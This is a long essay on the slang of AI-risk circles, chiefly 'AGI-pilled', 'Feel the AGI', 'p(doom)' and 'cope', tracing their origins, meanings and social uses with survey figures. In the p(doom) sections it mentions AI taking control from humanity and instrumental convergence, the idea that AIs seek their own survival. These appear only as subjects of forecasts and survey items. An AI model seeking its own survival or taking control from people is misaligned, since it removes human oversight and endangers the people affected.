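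Incel vocabulary spread fast. In *Wordpilled Slangmaxxing*, a chapter of the book Algospeak, the linguist Adam Aleksic describes polling his lecture audiences during 2024. About 40% of the students knew the vocabulary at Georgetown in March, 80% at Stanford in May, and all of them at Oberlin in September. These were different students at different universities, and people who go to hear a linguist talk about the internet may know more slang than most. But even a much smaller rise would mean that knowing these words no longer suggests any contact with incels.

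One commenter on Language Log explained that the speaker and listener both know some "community of weirdos" uses "-pilled" in earnest about misogyny, so it's funny to apply it to something as mundane as sleep or as esoteric as AGI. The joke flatters both of them for spending so much time online. Once everybody knows the suffix, getting the joke is less flattering, and "AGI-pilled" becomes mainly a short way to say that someone has been won over.

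### The first dated uses

The headline "The Man Who 'A.G.I.-Pilled' Google", listed by Language Log on 24 May 2025, is an early, firmly dated use of "AGI-pilled". The word must be older, because slang rarely starts in headlines, and one commenter remembered people asking in 2022 for someone to "pill" them on a subject. The headline writer evidently expected readers to understand the word but still put it in quotation marks. Two of the other five "-pilled" headlines on the list also use quotation marks, which another commenter took as reluctance to treat the word as legitimate.

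Some writers soon dropped those quotation marks. That October, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven used "How Silicon Valley got AGI-pilled" as a section heading in an essay comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory (reposted on the website leaf.dance as *Are you feeling it?*). The same month, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that many people at the Berkeley conference The Curve were "AGI-pilled". He put the term in quotation marks only the first time he used it in the article.

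The headline presumably means that somebody persuaded Google's leaders to organise the company's work around AGI, which is different from expecting AGI by a certain date.

### Four meanings

People use "AGI-pilled" in at least four senses, which are easiest to tell apart by what each implies about someone who *isn't* AGI-pilled.

| "AGI-pilled" | "Not AGI-pilled" |
|---|---|
| Expects AGI within a few years | Expects it much later, or never |
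| Thinks AGI will matter more than almost anything else | Thinks it will be one technology among many |
| Has changed jobs, plans or habits because of AGI | Has carried on as before |
| Reasons well about the future | Reasons badly about the future |

"AGI-pilled" ordinarily describes someone who believes that AGI will arrive soon and that it will matter a great deal. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. A manager might expect AI to do most office work by 2029 but expect the consequences to resemble those of the internet. A safety researcher might think AGI will decide the fate of humanity, but not for thirty years. Most people in the scene would probably hesitate to call either AGI-pilled. Someone can also hold both beliefs and not act on them, just as people who believe a bad diet is dangerous often keep eating badly.

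The strangest use of "AGI-pilled" is as a general compliment. In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon wrote that San Franciscans use it for people who reason well about the future. He called it a good proxy for human capital, the economists' term for the skills and knowledge that make someone productive.

He might be right that belief in AGI correlates with ability, since labs in San Francisco hire very able people and most of them talk about AGI. But if the labs select for both ability and belief, the two will go together among the people roon meets, whether or not belief is a sign of good reasoning. Belief has also probably become a weaker sign of good reasoning, because AGI is now a respectable subject in the city and people can pick up the belief socially. When most machine-learning researchers found talk of AGI embarrassing, anyone who took it seriously had probably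 thought about it independently.

As a compliment meaning "reasons well about the future", "AGI-pilled" also settles by definition whether good reasoning leads to an early date for AGI, which should stay an open question. A forecaster might study the evidence carefully and arrive at a median of 2045. Under this definition, either she is AGI-pilled, which would puzzle anyone who heard it, or her late date counts as poor reasoning before anyone has looked at her argument. Of the four senses, this one does the most to cast skeptics as naive. The sense about dates doesn't do this at all, since "he isn't AGI-pilled" may only mean that he expects AGI later.

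### What the suffix takes for granted

Both "She realised that the shop was closed" and "She didn't realise that the shop was closed" imply that the shop was closed. Linguists say that "realise" presupposes the truth of what follows it. "Believe" doesn't, since someone can believe that a shop is closed when it is open.

Used sincerely, "redpilled" works like "realise". A man on r/TheRedPill who said that his brother wasn't redpilled meant that his brother had failed to see a truth. The joking use is more like "is obsessed with". If you say that your aunt isn't fish oil–pilled, to adapt another of Tiffany's examples, you aren't implying anything about whether fish oil works.

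"AGI-pilled" can be a compliment, a tease or an insult. When a lab researcher says with approval that a new colleague is AGI-pilled, she probably means that he has realised something. His college friends might use the word to tease him about a fixation after he explains data centers to guests at a wedding. An economist who thinks AGI is a fad could use it as an insult, implying that believers have taken a drug and can no longer be argued with. All these speakers may agree about what an AGI-pilled person believes but differ over whether it's true and how sensibly he holds it. The listener has to infer the speaker's view from who is speaking and the setting.

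The ambiguity is useful when people describe themselves. A speaker can try out a large claim on a new acquaintance by saying "I'm getting pretty AGI-pilled", and can treat it as half a joke if the acquaintance laughs.

The pill metaphor carries other assumptions. In the film, Neo takes the pill without weighing any evidence. Someone else gives it to him, the change is sudden, and he can't go back. An admirer can see courage in this, because the redpilled person accepts a truth that makes life harder, while the one who takes the blue pill prefers comfort. A critic can point out that taking a pill doesn't involve an argument. The metaphor also has no good way to describe someone who changes their mind again. Another headline on the Language Log list is about a mother who "de-pilled" her teenage son, which makes losing a belief sound like recovery. Forecasters who talk about timelines can say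 that theirs have lengthened by three years without implying that their earlier view was an illness.

Someone who says a skeptic "isn't AGI-pilled" leaves room for disagreement, but adding "yet" treats his doubt as a stage that he will get through.

### Some hard cases

A researcher who expects AGI in five years, thinks it will be enormously important, and can't stand the San Francisco scene is AGI-pilled in her beliefs. She might still refuse the word because she doesn't want to sound like the people who use it, and a listener who took her refusal for skepticism would be wrong about her forecast. The label also depends on what other people expect. Five years was a very short timeline not long ago, but some well-known forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and among them she might seem moderate. She could then stop counting as AGI-pilled on dates without changing her forecast.

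Lee finds the word useful, though he is a doubter himself. In his October 2025 article in Understanding AI, he found AI impressive and expected it to keep improving, but didn't think human-level intelligence was very close. He applied "AGI-pilled" both to Daniel Kokotajlo, who ran a role-playing exercise at The Curve, and to Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, so the word doesn't imply optimism about AGI. Lee also used it for people who expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate and soon to replace remote workers outright. Kokotajlo and Soares would presumably accept those descriptions, so the label seems neutral.

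Lee's use of the term wasn't perfectly neutral, though. He put the AGI-pilled at one end of a spectrum, people who consider AI practically useless at the other, and himself in between. Readers will tend to assume that the middle is the sensible place to be. His example also shows that using the word is much weaker evidence of belief than accepting it as a description of oneself. Someone who says "AGI-pilled" has probably been following arguments about AI, but may think the AGI-pilled are mistaken.

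The last case is a job applicant who tells a lab that he is AGI-pilled because he thinks the lab wants to hear it. An applicant who expected AGI in 2060 could say the same thing. An interviewer would learn more by asking what he has read, where he disagrees with it, and what he has done differently as a result. Even his actions could mislead her, because AI labs pay well enough that leaving a job in finance for one may not be a sacrifice made from conviction.

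### Converting one by one

Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)* describes this kind of conversion from the perspective of someone who resisted it. During her first two years in San Francisco, she avoided AI doomers and anyone who claimed to be "building the machine god". Then people she knew began converting. A friend came to the city to decide whether to leave his finance job for a leading AI lab. He wondered aloud to her whether AI would be revolutionary or "just a normal technology like the internet or phones". Sun was amused because the internet and phones had seemed like big deals to her.

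To look into it properly, she asked friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know", made a reading list of forum posts and research papers, and used language models every day. By the end she wouldn't call herself a believer but had "updated" towards thinking that AI really matters. She ended by asking readers for their timelines.

Sun changed her mind gradually, through friends, reading and daily use of the tools, so "updated", the rationalist word for adjusting a probability, describes the change better than "AGI-pilled" does. Her request for introductions also treats being AGI-pilled as a matter of degree, although the pill metaphor implies that a person either is or isn't. She came to think that AGI works better as an object of faith, a banner for a field and a shibboleth than as a technical milestone. She describes the AGI-pilled as sharing a belief that machines will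 soon surpass us and a "feeling of existential weight", without much minding which milestone counts.

Her friends' conversions would give her a good reason to take the view seriously if several of them had studied the matter separately and reached the same conclusion. But if each had been swayed by the one before, ten converts would be little better evidence than one. The same doubt applies to a remark by the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, quoted by CJR (2025), that "person after person" from AI labs and government had been telling him AGI was about to arrive. Those people may well have been talking to each other.

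### "Feel the AGI"

"Feel the AGI" is an older phrase used in much the same way as "AGI-pilled". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, is said to have led chants of it at team meetings, according to a passage by Heaven that Machine Learning Times quotes. An article in Tech Policy Press treats the chants as an example of the mysticism around the term AGI. In March 2025 Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the New York Times, used the phrase to explain his own views. His column, which the Oman Observer reprinted, opens with statements that each begin "I believe", like a creed. One was that some AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027.

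Somebody on LessWrong tried to get the phrase defined, in a thread called *What is the best / most proper definition of "Feeling the AGI" there is?* The person asking had used it for friends who "have that realization of where we are heading", which takes for granted that we are heading there. The replies disagreed about what sort of thing it is:

- One person thought it meant being able to infer the consequences of AGI without saying anything completely idiotic. Someone who pictures a few call-center layoffs doesn't feel the AGI, while someone who pictures trillions of brilliant, autonomous agents covering the planet in robot factories does. Lee, this person added, "definitely does not".
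- Another thought it was about attention. Plenty of people agree, when reminded, that transformative AI is probably coming, and then write a twenty-year plan that ignores it. A person who feels the AGI remembers without the reminder.
- To a third, it meant getting caught in an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because those around them hold it. On this reading, anyone who had examined the evidence carefully was doing something else, even if their timelines were short.

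Someone objected to the last of these phrases, saying that a person can think carefully about timelines and also have feelings about the result. The reply was that the phrase applied only to people who based their forecasts on those feelings.

People in the thread use the same words as a compliment and an accusation without the suffix "-pilled", so the suffix can't be the whole reason "AGI-pilled" is so ambiguous. People in the scene admire anyone who grasped early how much AI would matter, but they also worry about believing things because their friends do. A short phrase for "she believes in AGI" will come to express both attitudes. The person who offered the call-center test added that someone can feel the AGI and still be wrong about what it will do. That makes feeling the AGI a minimum standard for joining the discussion, which is less flattering than roon's use of "AGI-pilled". Even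 so, Lee, who writes about AI for a living, was judged to have failed it.

### The companies and "AGI"

As "AGI-pilled" spread, the companies that had made "AGI" famous grew wary of that term. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "AGI" in 1997, and Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised it in the early 2000s to distinguish their ambitions from work on AI that could do only one task. By the mid-2020s it had become a slogan. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) listed Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg among the executives who had been promoting it, but reported that the mood had changed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to an excerpt from the article, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. In December, The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand* (2025) reported that technology bosses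 were "jumping ship for any other term they can find", and a passage reproduced by Feedbagel names OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The Verge compares "AGI" to teenage slang that becomes embarrassing once teachers use it. Markers of membership do lose their appeal when outsiders adopt them, but companies usually want the public to recognise their slogans, so popularity alone is an odd reason to drop the term. Sun's essay suggests better reasons. Dario Amodei finds the term too "religious" and too much like science fiction. The companies were also turning towards products they could sell, and promising AGI invites awkward questions about what would count as AGI. For OpenAI, the definition also mattered legally. Its contract with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at systems capable of $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft stood to lose its rights to the technology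 once OpenAI reached it.

The retreat was never complete. Merriam-Webster now has an entry for "AGI", which quotes a post by Altman saying that "for sure we are focused on AGI". In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'* that recent research papers disagreed and proposed new ways to measure AGI.

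A company can drop "AGI" from its press releases without affecting "AGI-pilled", because the slang describes people and speakers can use it without defining AGI. The word would be harder to keep using if people agreed with Huang that AGI is already here, since nobody could then be AGI-pilled for expecting it soon. Speakers might still use it for people who think AGI matters more than anything else, or they might attach "-pilled" to whatever comes next. Heaven had already noticed "superintelligence" taking over as talk of AGI became commonplace.

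## "P(doom)": a probability used as a greeting

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The term uses mathematical notation, in which P(rain) means the probability of rain, and the word "doom" turns it into a joke. "AGI-pilled" describes a believer, but anyone can have a p(doom), even someone who puts it at zero.

### From a LessWrong comment to the news

The earliest known use of the term is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong by Tim Tyler, a programmer, who wondered why p(doom) "has apparently been so consistently overestimated". He pointed out that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and that those who do often have a plan to save everyone. He also suspected attention-seeking. His examples included the Doomsday Clock, so he wasn't writing only about AI. A year later he argued that anyone interested in p(doom) should be wary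 of asking the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI risk, because it wanted their money to prevent doom. Readers voted that comment down to minus four.

*Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post from around 2010, separates five things people might mean by "doom", including the death of billions, human extinction, and the loss of most of the future's value. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors who rebuild, while a permanent dystopia could ruin the future without killing everyone.

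A LessWrong reader who looked for later uses of the term found none until late 2021, when the safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion, though people may have said it in private before then. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes p(doom) as an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s. If the main evidence for that is Tyler's comments, the joke partly made fun of the rationalists.

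P(doom) became widely known in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That July, the philosopher Eisikovits wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023) that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions for a few months. ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) introduced the question to Australians the same month. In December, Kevin Roose covered it in the New York Times under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". Android Authority, drawing on Roose's article, explained that the metric had started as a tongue-in-cheek way to say how worried someone was. Business Insider treated it as new slang, alongside "rizz". According to *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025), asking for someone's p(doom) became almost common even outside Silicon Valley.

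Many people still hadn't heard of p(doom) in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger of AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Insiders had been sharing these estimates over drinks for years. Since that September, recognising the term has been weaker evidence that someone is an insider, though asking a stranger at a party for their p(doom) probably still suggests it.

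### The question at a party

Levin, in *The doom scale*, compares asking for someone's p(doom) to remarking on the weather. She had worked at an AI startup in San Francisco for almost a year and had heard the question at many social gatherings. One evening, in a mansion whose ten residents all worked in tech, Kevin, a researcher at a large AI company, asked for hers. Diana, a product manager, said her own was 35% and Kevin's was around 60%, "even though he bought a Tesla this week", so perhaps he didn't really believe it. She then recited other people's numbers: 20 to 30% for Elon Musk, 10 to 50% for Dario Amodei, and 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI will kill everyone.

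Levin wasn't sure whether "the end" meant extinction, global unemployment or an economic crisis. She settled on "maybe twenty", mainly because she is an optimist by nature. Nobody seems to have minded that she didn't know exactly what she was giving the probability of. Diana's joke about the Tesla doesn't prove much either, because someone who expects the world to end soon has less reason to save. Levin reports that some people with high estimates are spending their money quickly.

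This is one writer's account of one kind of party, but others have described the same habit. Guests at dinners held by Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future, would start conversations by asking "What's your p(doom)?" or "What are your timelines?" These questions work well as openers because they can be answered in one word, and the person asking will usually want to know the reasons.

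### Why rationalists ask for a number

A subjective probability measures how strongly a person expects something, and it doesn't have to come from counting past cases. A voter can give a candidate a 30% chance of winning next year's election, even though that election will happen only once. Leaving aside any taste for gambling, that voter should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the candidate wins.

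Rationalists like these numbers because words are vague. One person's "serious risk" may be 2% and another's 60%, so two people can use the same phrase without noticing that they disagree. Numbers also make it easier to see how much someone has changed their mind. A critic of p(doom) on LessWrong imagines a man who puts the odds of extinction at 99 to 1, then learns about a promising safety technique and moves to 9 to 1. His probability has only dropped from 99% to 90%, but his odds have fallen by a factor of eleven, so he must consider the technique very good news. People who only ask for his latest number will learn that he is still a pessimist, but not how much the technique changed his mind.

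Forecasters can also score numerical forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Over hundreds of forecasts, the scores show whose forecasts deserve attention.

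P(doom) can't be scored against outcomes. Nobody would be left to score it if AI killed everyone, and survival would be a single result, which can't show whether the risk had been 1% or 30%. A pessimist can't easily bet on it either, because he expects to be dead if he wins. Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, who used London's parish death records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 in 100 children born there died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his calculations. A good record on smaller questions about AI is some reason to trust a person's p(doom), but most people who state one at a party have no such record.

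### One forecaster with four honest answers

Suppose someone asks a forecaster called Ana for her p(doom). She gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2100. Whenever it arrives, she thinks there is a 25% chance that it will take control from humanity, and a 50% chance that humans will go extinct if it does. Assume that any catastrophe would follow AGI promptly.

| What the question might mean | Calculation | Ana's answer |
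|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AGI that arrives by 2035 | 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 | 5% |
| Extinction from AGI that arrives by 2100 | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 | 10% |
| AI takeover, with AGI arriving by 2100 | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |
| AI takeover, if AGI arrives | 0.25 | 25% |

All four answers are true, and the highest is five times the lowest, so Ana could sound like a moderate or a worrier at the same party without changing her mind.

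The ambiguity can even reverse who seems more worried. Ben doubts that today's methods lead to AGI and gives it only a 5% chance by 2035, though he agrees with Ana about 2100. But he thinks real AGI would be very hard to control, so he puts the chance that it would take over at 50%. Ben puts the chance of extinction from AGI that arrives by 2035 at 1.25%, compared with Ana's 5%, but for AGI that arrives by 2100 his figure is 20% and hers is 10%. A listener who hears only Ben's 1.25% will think he isn't afraid of AI, when he is afraid of a kind of AI that he doesn't expect soon.

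Real forecasts vary in the same way. Lists of public figures' numbers give about 50% for Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, but that was his probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20% for extinction alone. The campaign group PauseAI cites a study in which experts gave 3% to an existential catastrophe from AI and 12% to a lesser catastrophe. Some people also count disasters in which humans use AI as a weapon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists this as one of two main dangers. The other is that humans lose control of AI, and Ana's figures cover only that one. One LessWrong writer has met people who put their p(doom) at about zero because they think AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity but would keep a few thousand people alive.

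### Isaac King's case against the term

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people who worry about AI risk to stop using the term altogether. King labelled the post "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. P(doom) is ambiguous. It might mean that AI kills us within ten years, or within two hundred, or soon after AGI arrives, and people who don't say which will talk past each other.
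2. It persuades badly. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and a strange way of talking makes a strange claim easier to reject.
3. It has become a shibboleth. Worried people celebrate when someone in power uses it, their opponents mock it, and many people give a high number to show that they belong.
4. Using it to show belonging distorts discussion of the actual probabilities. It also makes "doomers" look like a single group, which critics can dismiss as soon as one member argues badly.
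5. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore avoid it. They should say exactly what they mean to anyone who understands probability, and use ordinary phrases such as "It's risky" with everyone else.

Ana's four answers support the first premise. In a later LessWrong thread, someone objected that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no clearer than "my p(doom) is 50%". That is true, but the vagueness of the second phrase is harder to notice because 50% sounds like a measurement.

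King points out that campaigners convinced the public of the dangers of nuclear war and climate change without centring their case on Bayesian probability. One reader replied that "It's risky" invites the retort that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, which is hard to answer without talking about probabilities. King answered that the opponent would then be the one bringing up probabilities. Some outsiders do react as King predicts. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way to express the strength of a belief. But in the alarm of September 2026, Axios picked out the bare odds of 10% or 20% as the chilling part. Those numbers came from people who build AI, which may have mattered more than their form, and public attention isn't the same as agreement, but the episode makes it hard to argue that percentages have no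 effect on the public.

The same reader also objected to the third premise, writing that the belief that AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone is a shibboleth a thousand times stronger than the phrase, and much easier to mock. King disagreed, arguing that people react more to short, familiar terms than to ideas. For instance, people who speak approvingly of eugenics will be hated, but they can talk about embryo selection and be taken seriously.

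Using the phrase "p(doom)" is probably better evidence that someone has taken part in the conversation, while believing in doom is better evidence of which side they took. A retired teacher who says she is terrified that AI will kill us all holds the belief, but she doesn't sound as if she has spent any time in Berkeley. An engineer who says his p(doom) is a tenth of a percent does, although he thinks the danger is tiny. The reader is surely right about mockery, since opponents who laugh at "p(doom)" are mostly laughing at the idea of doom and would find another word for it if the phrase disappeared. If so, King's advice would make newcomers feel less like outsiders but wouldn't protect worried people from much ridicule.

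### What a stated number tells a listener

PauseAI publishes a list of well-known people's p(doom) estimates alongside the risks of Russian roulette, weekly BASE jumping and shark attacks. Others have compiled similar lists, and the estimates across them range from zero to near certainty.

| Person | Stated p(doom) | What they said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, investor | 0% | |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |
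| Nate Silver, statistician | 5–10% | |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | About 20% | |
| Geoffrey Irving, safety researcher | 50% | If someone creates superintelligence |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Above 95% | |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9–99.999999% | |

LeCun thinks the fear of extinction is absurd, but he answered with a probability, as the worriers do. So did the software engineer Grady Booch, who put his p(doom) at about the probability of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. The joke works only for people who know the custom of giving a p(doom). By giving tiny numbers, both men reject the worry and also show that they have been in the argument long enough to be asked. Someone who thinks the question is meaningless and won't answer it is harder to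 list, though compilers have tried. Sam Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously" and Demis Hassabis called it worth researching really carefully, and one list gives both men as "above 0%".

A p(doom) number is only weak evidence that the person giving it has thought about the question. Bengio explained some of the reasoning behind his 20%. He gave AI about a 50% chance of reaching human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Levin also said 20%, so a listener who wants to know how much thought went into either number has to ask how the person reached it.

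A stated p(doom) is better at showing which camp someone is in, especially at the extremes. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show on the subject, thinks the answer may give only about one bit of information, namely whether a person is somewhere between 10% and 90% or very confident one way or the other. He still finds it useful. In his view, a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had given a number above 90% and Ball one below 0.1%. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has given his number as 10–90%, which rules out little except strong confidence either way. The odds at 99.999999% are a hundred thousand times those at 99.9%, but it's hard to imagine what evidence could separate the two, so the extra nines mostly add emphasis.

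Because people can infer your camp from your number, you have a motive to adjust it. King recalls a Twitter joke, which he couldn't find again, that too low a p(doom) now gets you banned from the cuddle pile of the effective altruists, a movement that overlaps with the rationalists. Accelerationists presumably face pressure to give a low one. You also can't tell from a low number why someone chose it. A person who expects AGI next year and trusts the labs to control it can be in the same calm camp as a person who thinks AGI is a fantasy, although they disagree about nearly everything else.

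Finally, a number may show whom the speaker trusts. Diana gave three famous people's figures along with her own. She didn't recite them very accurately, since the usual lists give 10–20% for Musk and 10–25% for Amodei, but the names show whose opinions count in that living room. Deference can change a number a great deal. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, as putting the risk at more than 50%. That was his independent impression. After allowing for the views of others, he said 10–20%. If those others had also allowed for Hinton's opinion, averaging everyone's final numbers would count some opinions twice.

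Figures like these appear in research as well as at parties. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks p(doom) into four component probabilities and picks values that reproduce various experts' totals, taken from PauseAI's list. The paper describes its inputs as rough guesses and makes no predictions from them, but a reader who sees only the finished table may think that economists have measured the risk.

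### Do the people who know the words worry more?

Everyone on these lists chose to give a number. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed less famous experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with four AI safety terms. Despite the paper's title, the published results don't include anyone's p(doom).

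| Term | Rough meaning | Know it well or fairly well | Have at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AIs with different goals will seek some of the same things, such as survival | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

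The abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had *heard of* instrumental convergence; 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better. These experts also had trouble with specialised terms from ordinary machine learning. About 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn from data. The respondents knew less about AI safety than about their own field, but comparing safety terms with "logistic regression", which almost everyone knew, exaggerates the gap.

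People who knew the safety terms were somewhat more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity with the term predicts only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry extended beyond people who knew the vocabulary, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

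Field suggests that some skepticism may stem from unfamiliarity with the research, and *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats the point more firmly, as a partial explanation of why experts disagree. Learning the arguments may well make some people worry, but worried people also seek them out, and an engineer who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to learn what instrumental convergence means. People who know more about astrology are presumably also more likely to believe in it, but few would conclude that its critics are skeptical because they haven't read enough about it.

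A person's job or friends could also produce both the vocabulary and the worry. Safety researchers learn the terms at work, and many took the work because they were already worried. Every average reported for them in Field's survey is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered those questions, but seven people can affect the results when only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research. The people who ignored his email may also differ from those who answered it.

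One part of the survey could test cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their worry rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading an essay for a few minutes is also a poor test of how years of socializing with people who all have a p(doom) might affect someone.

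## "Cope": explaining a skeptic's view instead of answering it

Someone who calls an opinion "cope" claims that the other person holds it because it is less upsetting than the truth. Making this charge takes one word and no knowledge of AI. It is also hard to answer, because the accuser can call any further argument more cope.

### From football to AI

People have used "cope" as a verb for centuries, but the slang noun is recent. O'Toole (2026), in *Word*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to a tweet of 10 October 2016, three years before the earliest example in Wiktionary. The tweeter, a college football follower, wondered whether talk that Florida was scared of Louisiana State was "just a cope for rival fans". The tweeter didn't explain the noun, so other people were probably already using it.

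Incels gave the word a harsher use. According to Know Your Meme's *Cope / Seethe*, an Urban Dictionary entry from August 2019 defined a cope as a way of rejecting "a harsh truth" in favour of a less disturbing belief. Incels applied the word to remedies they thought useless. One might call going to the gym a cope because he was sure women would reject him anyway. They assumed that the bleakest view was true, so any hopeful view had to be a comfort. The word is still most useful to whoever has the grimmer forecast. "AI won't take my job" is much easier to dismiss as cope than "AI will kill my children", although either might be false.

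The noun "cope" spread on 4chan in the summer of 2019 along with "copium", an imaginary drug for people who can't face facts. Its use jumped around the 2020 US election, when people used it to mock their political opponents. One Twitter account devoted to Republicans who couldn't accept Donald Trump's defeat gained over 205,000 followers in four months. By January 2025 the word had reached a Long Island newspaper, where The East Hampton Star's *The Copium of the Masses* (2025) explained it with the example of a teenager who blames a failed driving test on the instructor's briefcase. A stranger replies, "Sounds like cope to me." The columnist added that telling someone to "cope and seethe" means telling them to shut up and deal with it.

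That same week, the writer Noah Carl applied the word to AI at length in *Yes, you're going to be replaced* (2025). He used to dislike "cope" because it seemed to mean only defending a position the speaker disagreed with. He changed his mind once he took it to mean defending a position that "you really should have abandoned". He finds two kinds of cope about AI, especially among conservatives. Some people say AI can't do very much, while others admit that it can but expect the effects to be largely or wholly good.

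On Carl's preferred definition, a critic has to show that a position is untenable before calling it cope. He mostly does this for the first kind, with evidence that would be just as strong without the word. In one study he cites, physicians comparing answers to patients' questions preferred the AI's in 79% of cases. In another, 94% of AI-written exam answers at a British university went undetected.

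### The quarrel over "AI denialism"

Other writers have made the same charge under a more respectable name. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* (2025), the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three kinds of "AI denialism" in the press: articles that call AI incompetent, articles that call it a "stochastic parrot" (a machine that strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them), and articles that expect it to have little effect on the economy. He calls attempts to pretend that no revolution is coming "little more than cope".

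Mounk does answer each view. He tells people who think AI is incompetent to try using it, and notes that Jia Tolentino, whose New Yorker essay is his main example, had written that she had never used it. He answers the parrot objection by saying that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in seconds will change the world however it works inside. To those who doubt the economic effects, he replies that large organisations take years to adopt a new technology, and that the internet transformed the economy despite the dotcom crash.

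The last of these answers is about the future, and Mounk is less sure of it than his title suggests. Economists often point out that earlier inventions destroyed some jobs and created others. Mounk suspects that AI will break this pattern, but he calls it "at best an open question". If the question is open, it is hard to describe an economist who expects the pattern to continue as being in denial.

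In late 2025, Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, argued in VentureBeat that the public had fallen into collective denial, the first stage of grief, at the prospect of humans losing their "cognitive supremacy". He called talk of a bubble a "societal defense mechanism". As evidence against a bubble, he cited a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their AI investment in 2025 and 91% planned to do so in 2026. But investment also rises during a bubble, so these figures are weak evidence against one. His stronger evidence is that AI had become far more capable than most computer scientists had predicted five years earlier.

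Two critics replied to another version of his essay in January 2026. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), the lawyer Richard Stevens pointed out that Rosenberg had confused denialism, the rejection of established facts, with denial, a psychological reaction to something unpleasant. Someone who says that nobody uses language models is a denialist, whatever their mood. Thinking that AI shares are overpriced is a disagreement with Rosenberg, and a frightened person and a calm one might well share that opinion. Stevens also complained that Rosenberg hadn't named any denialists, so readers couldn't check whether anyone held the views he was diagnosing.

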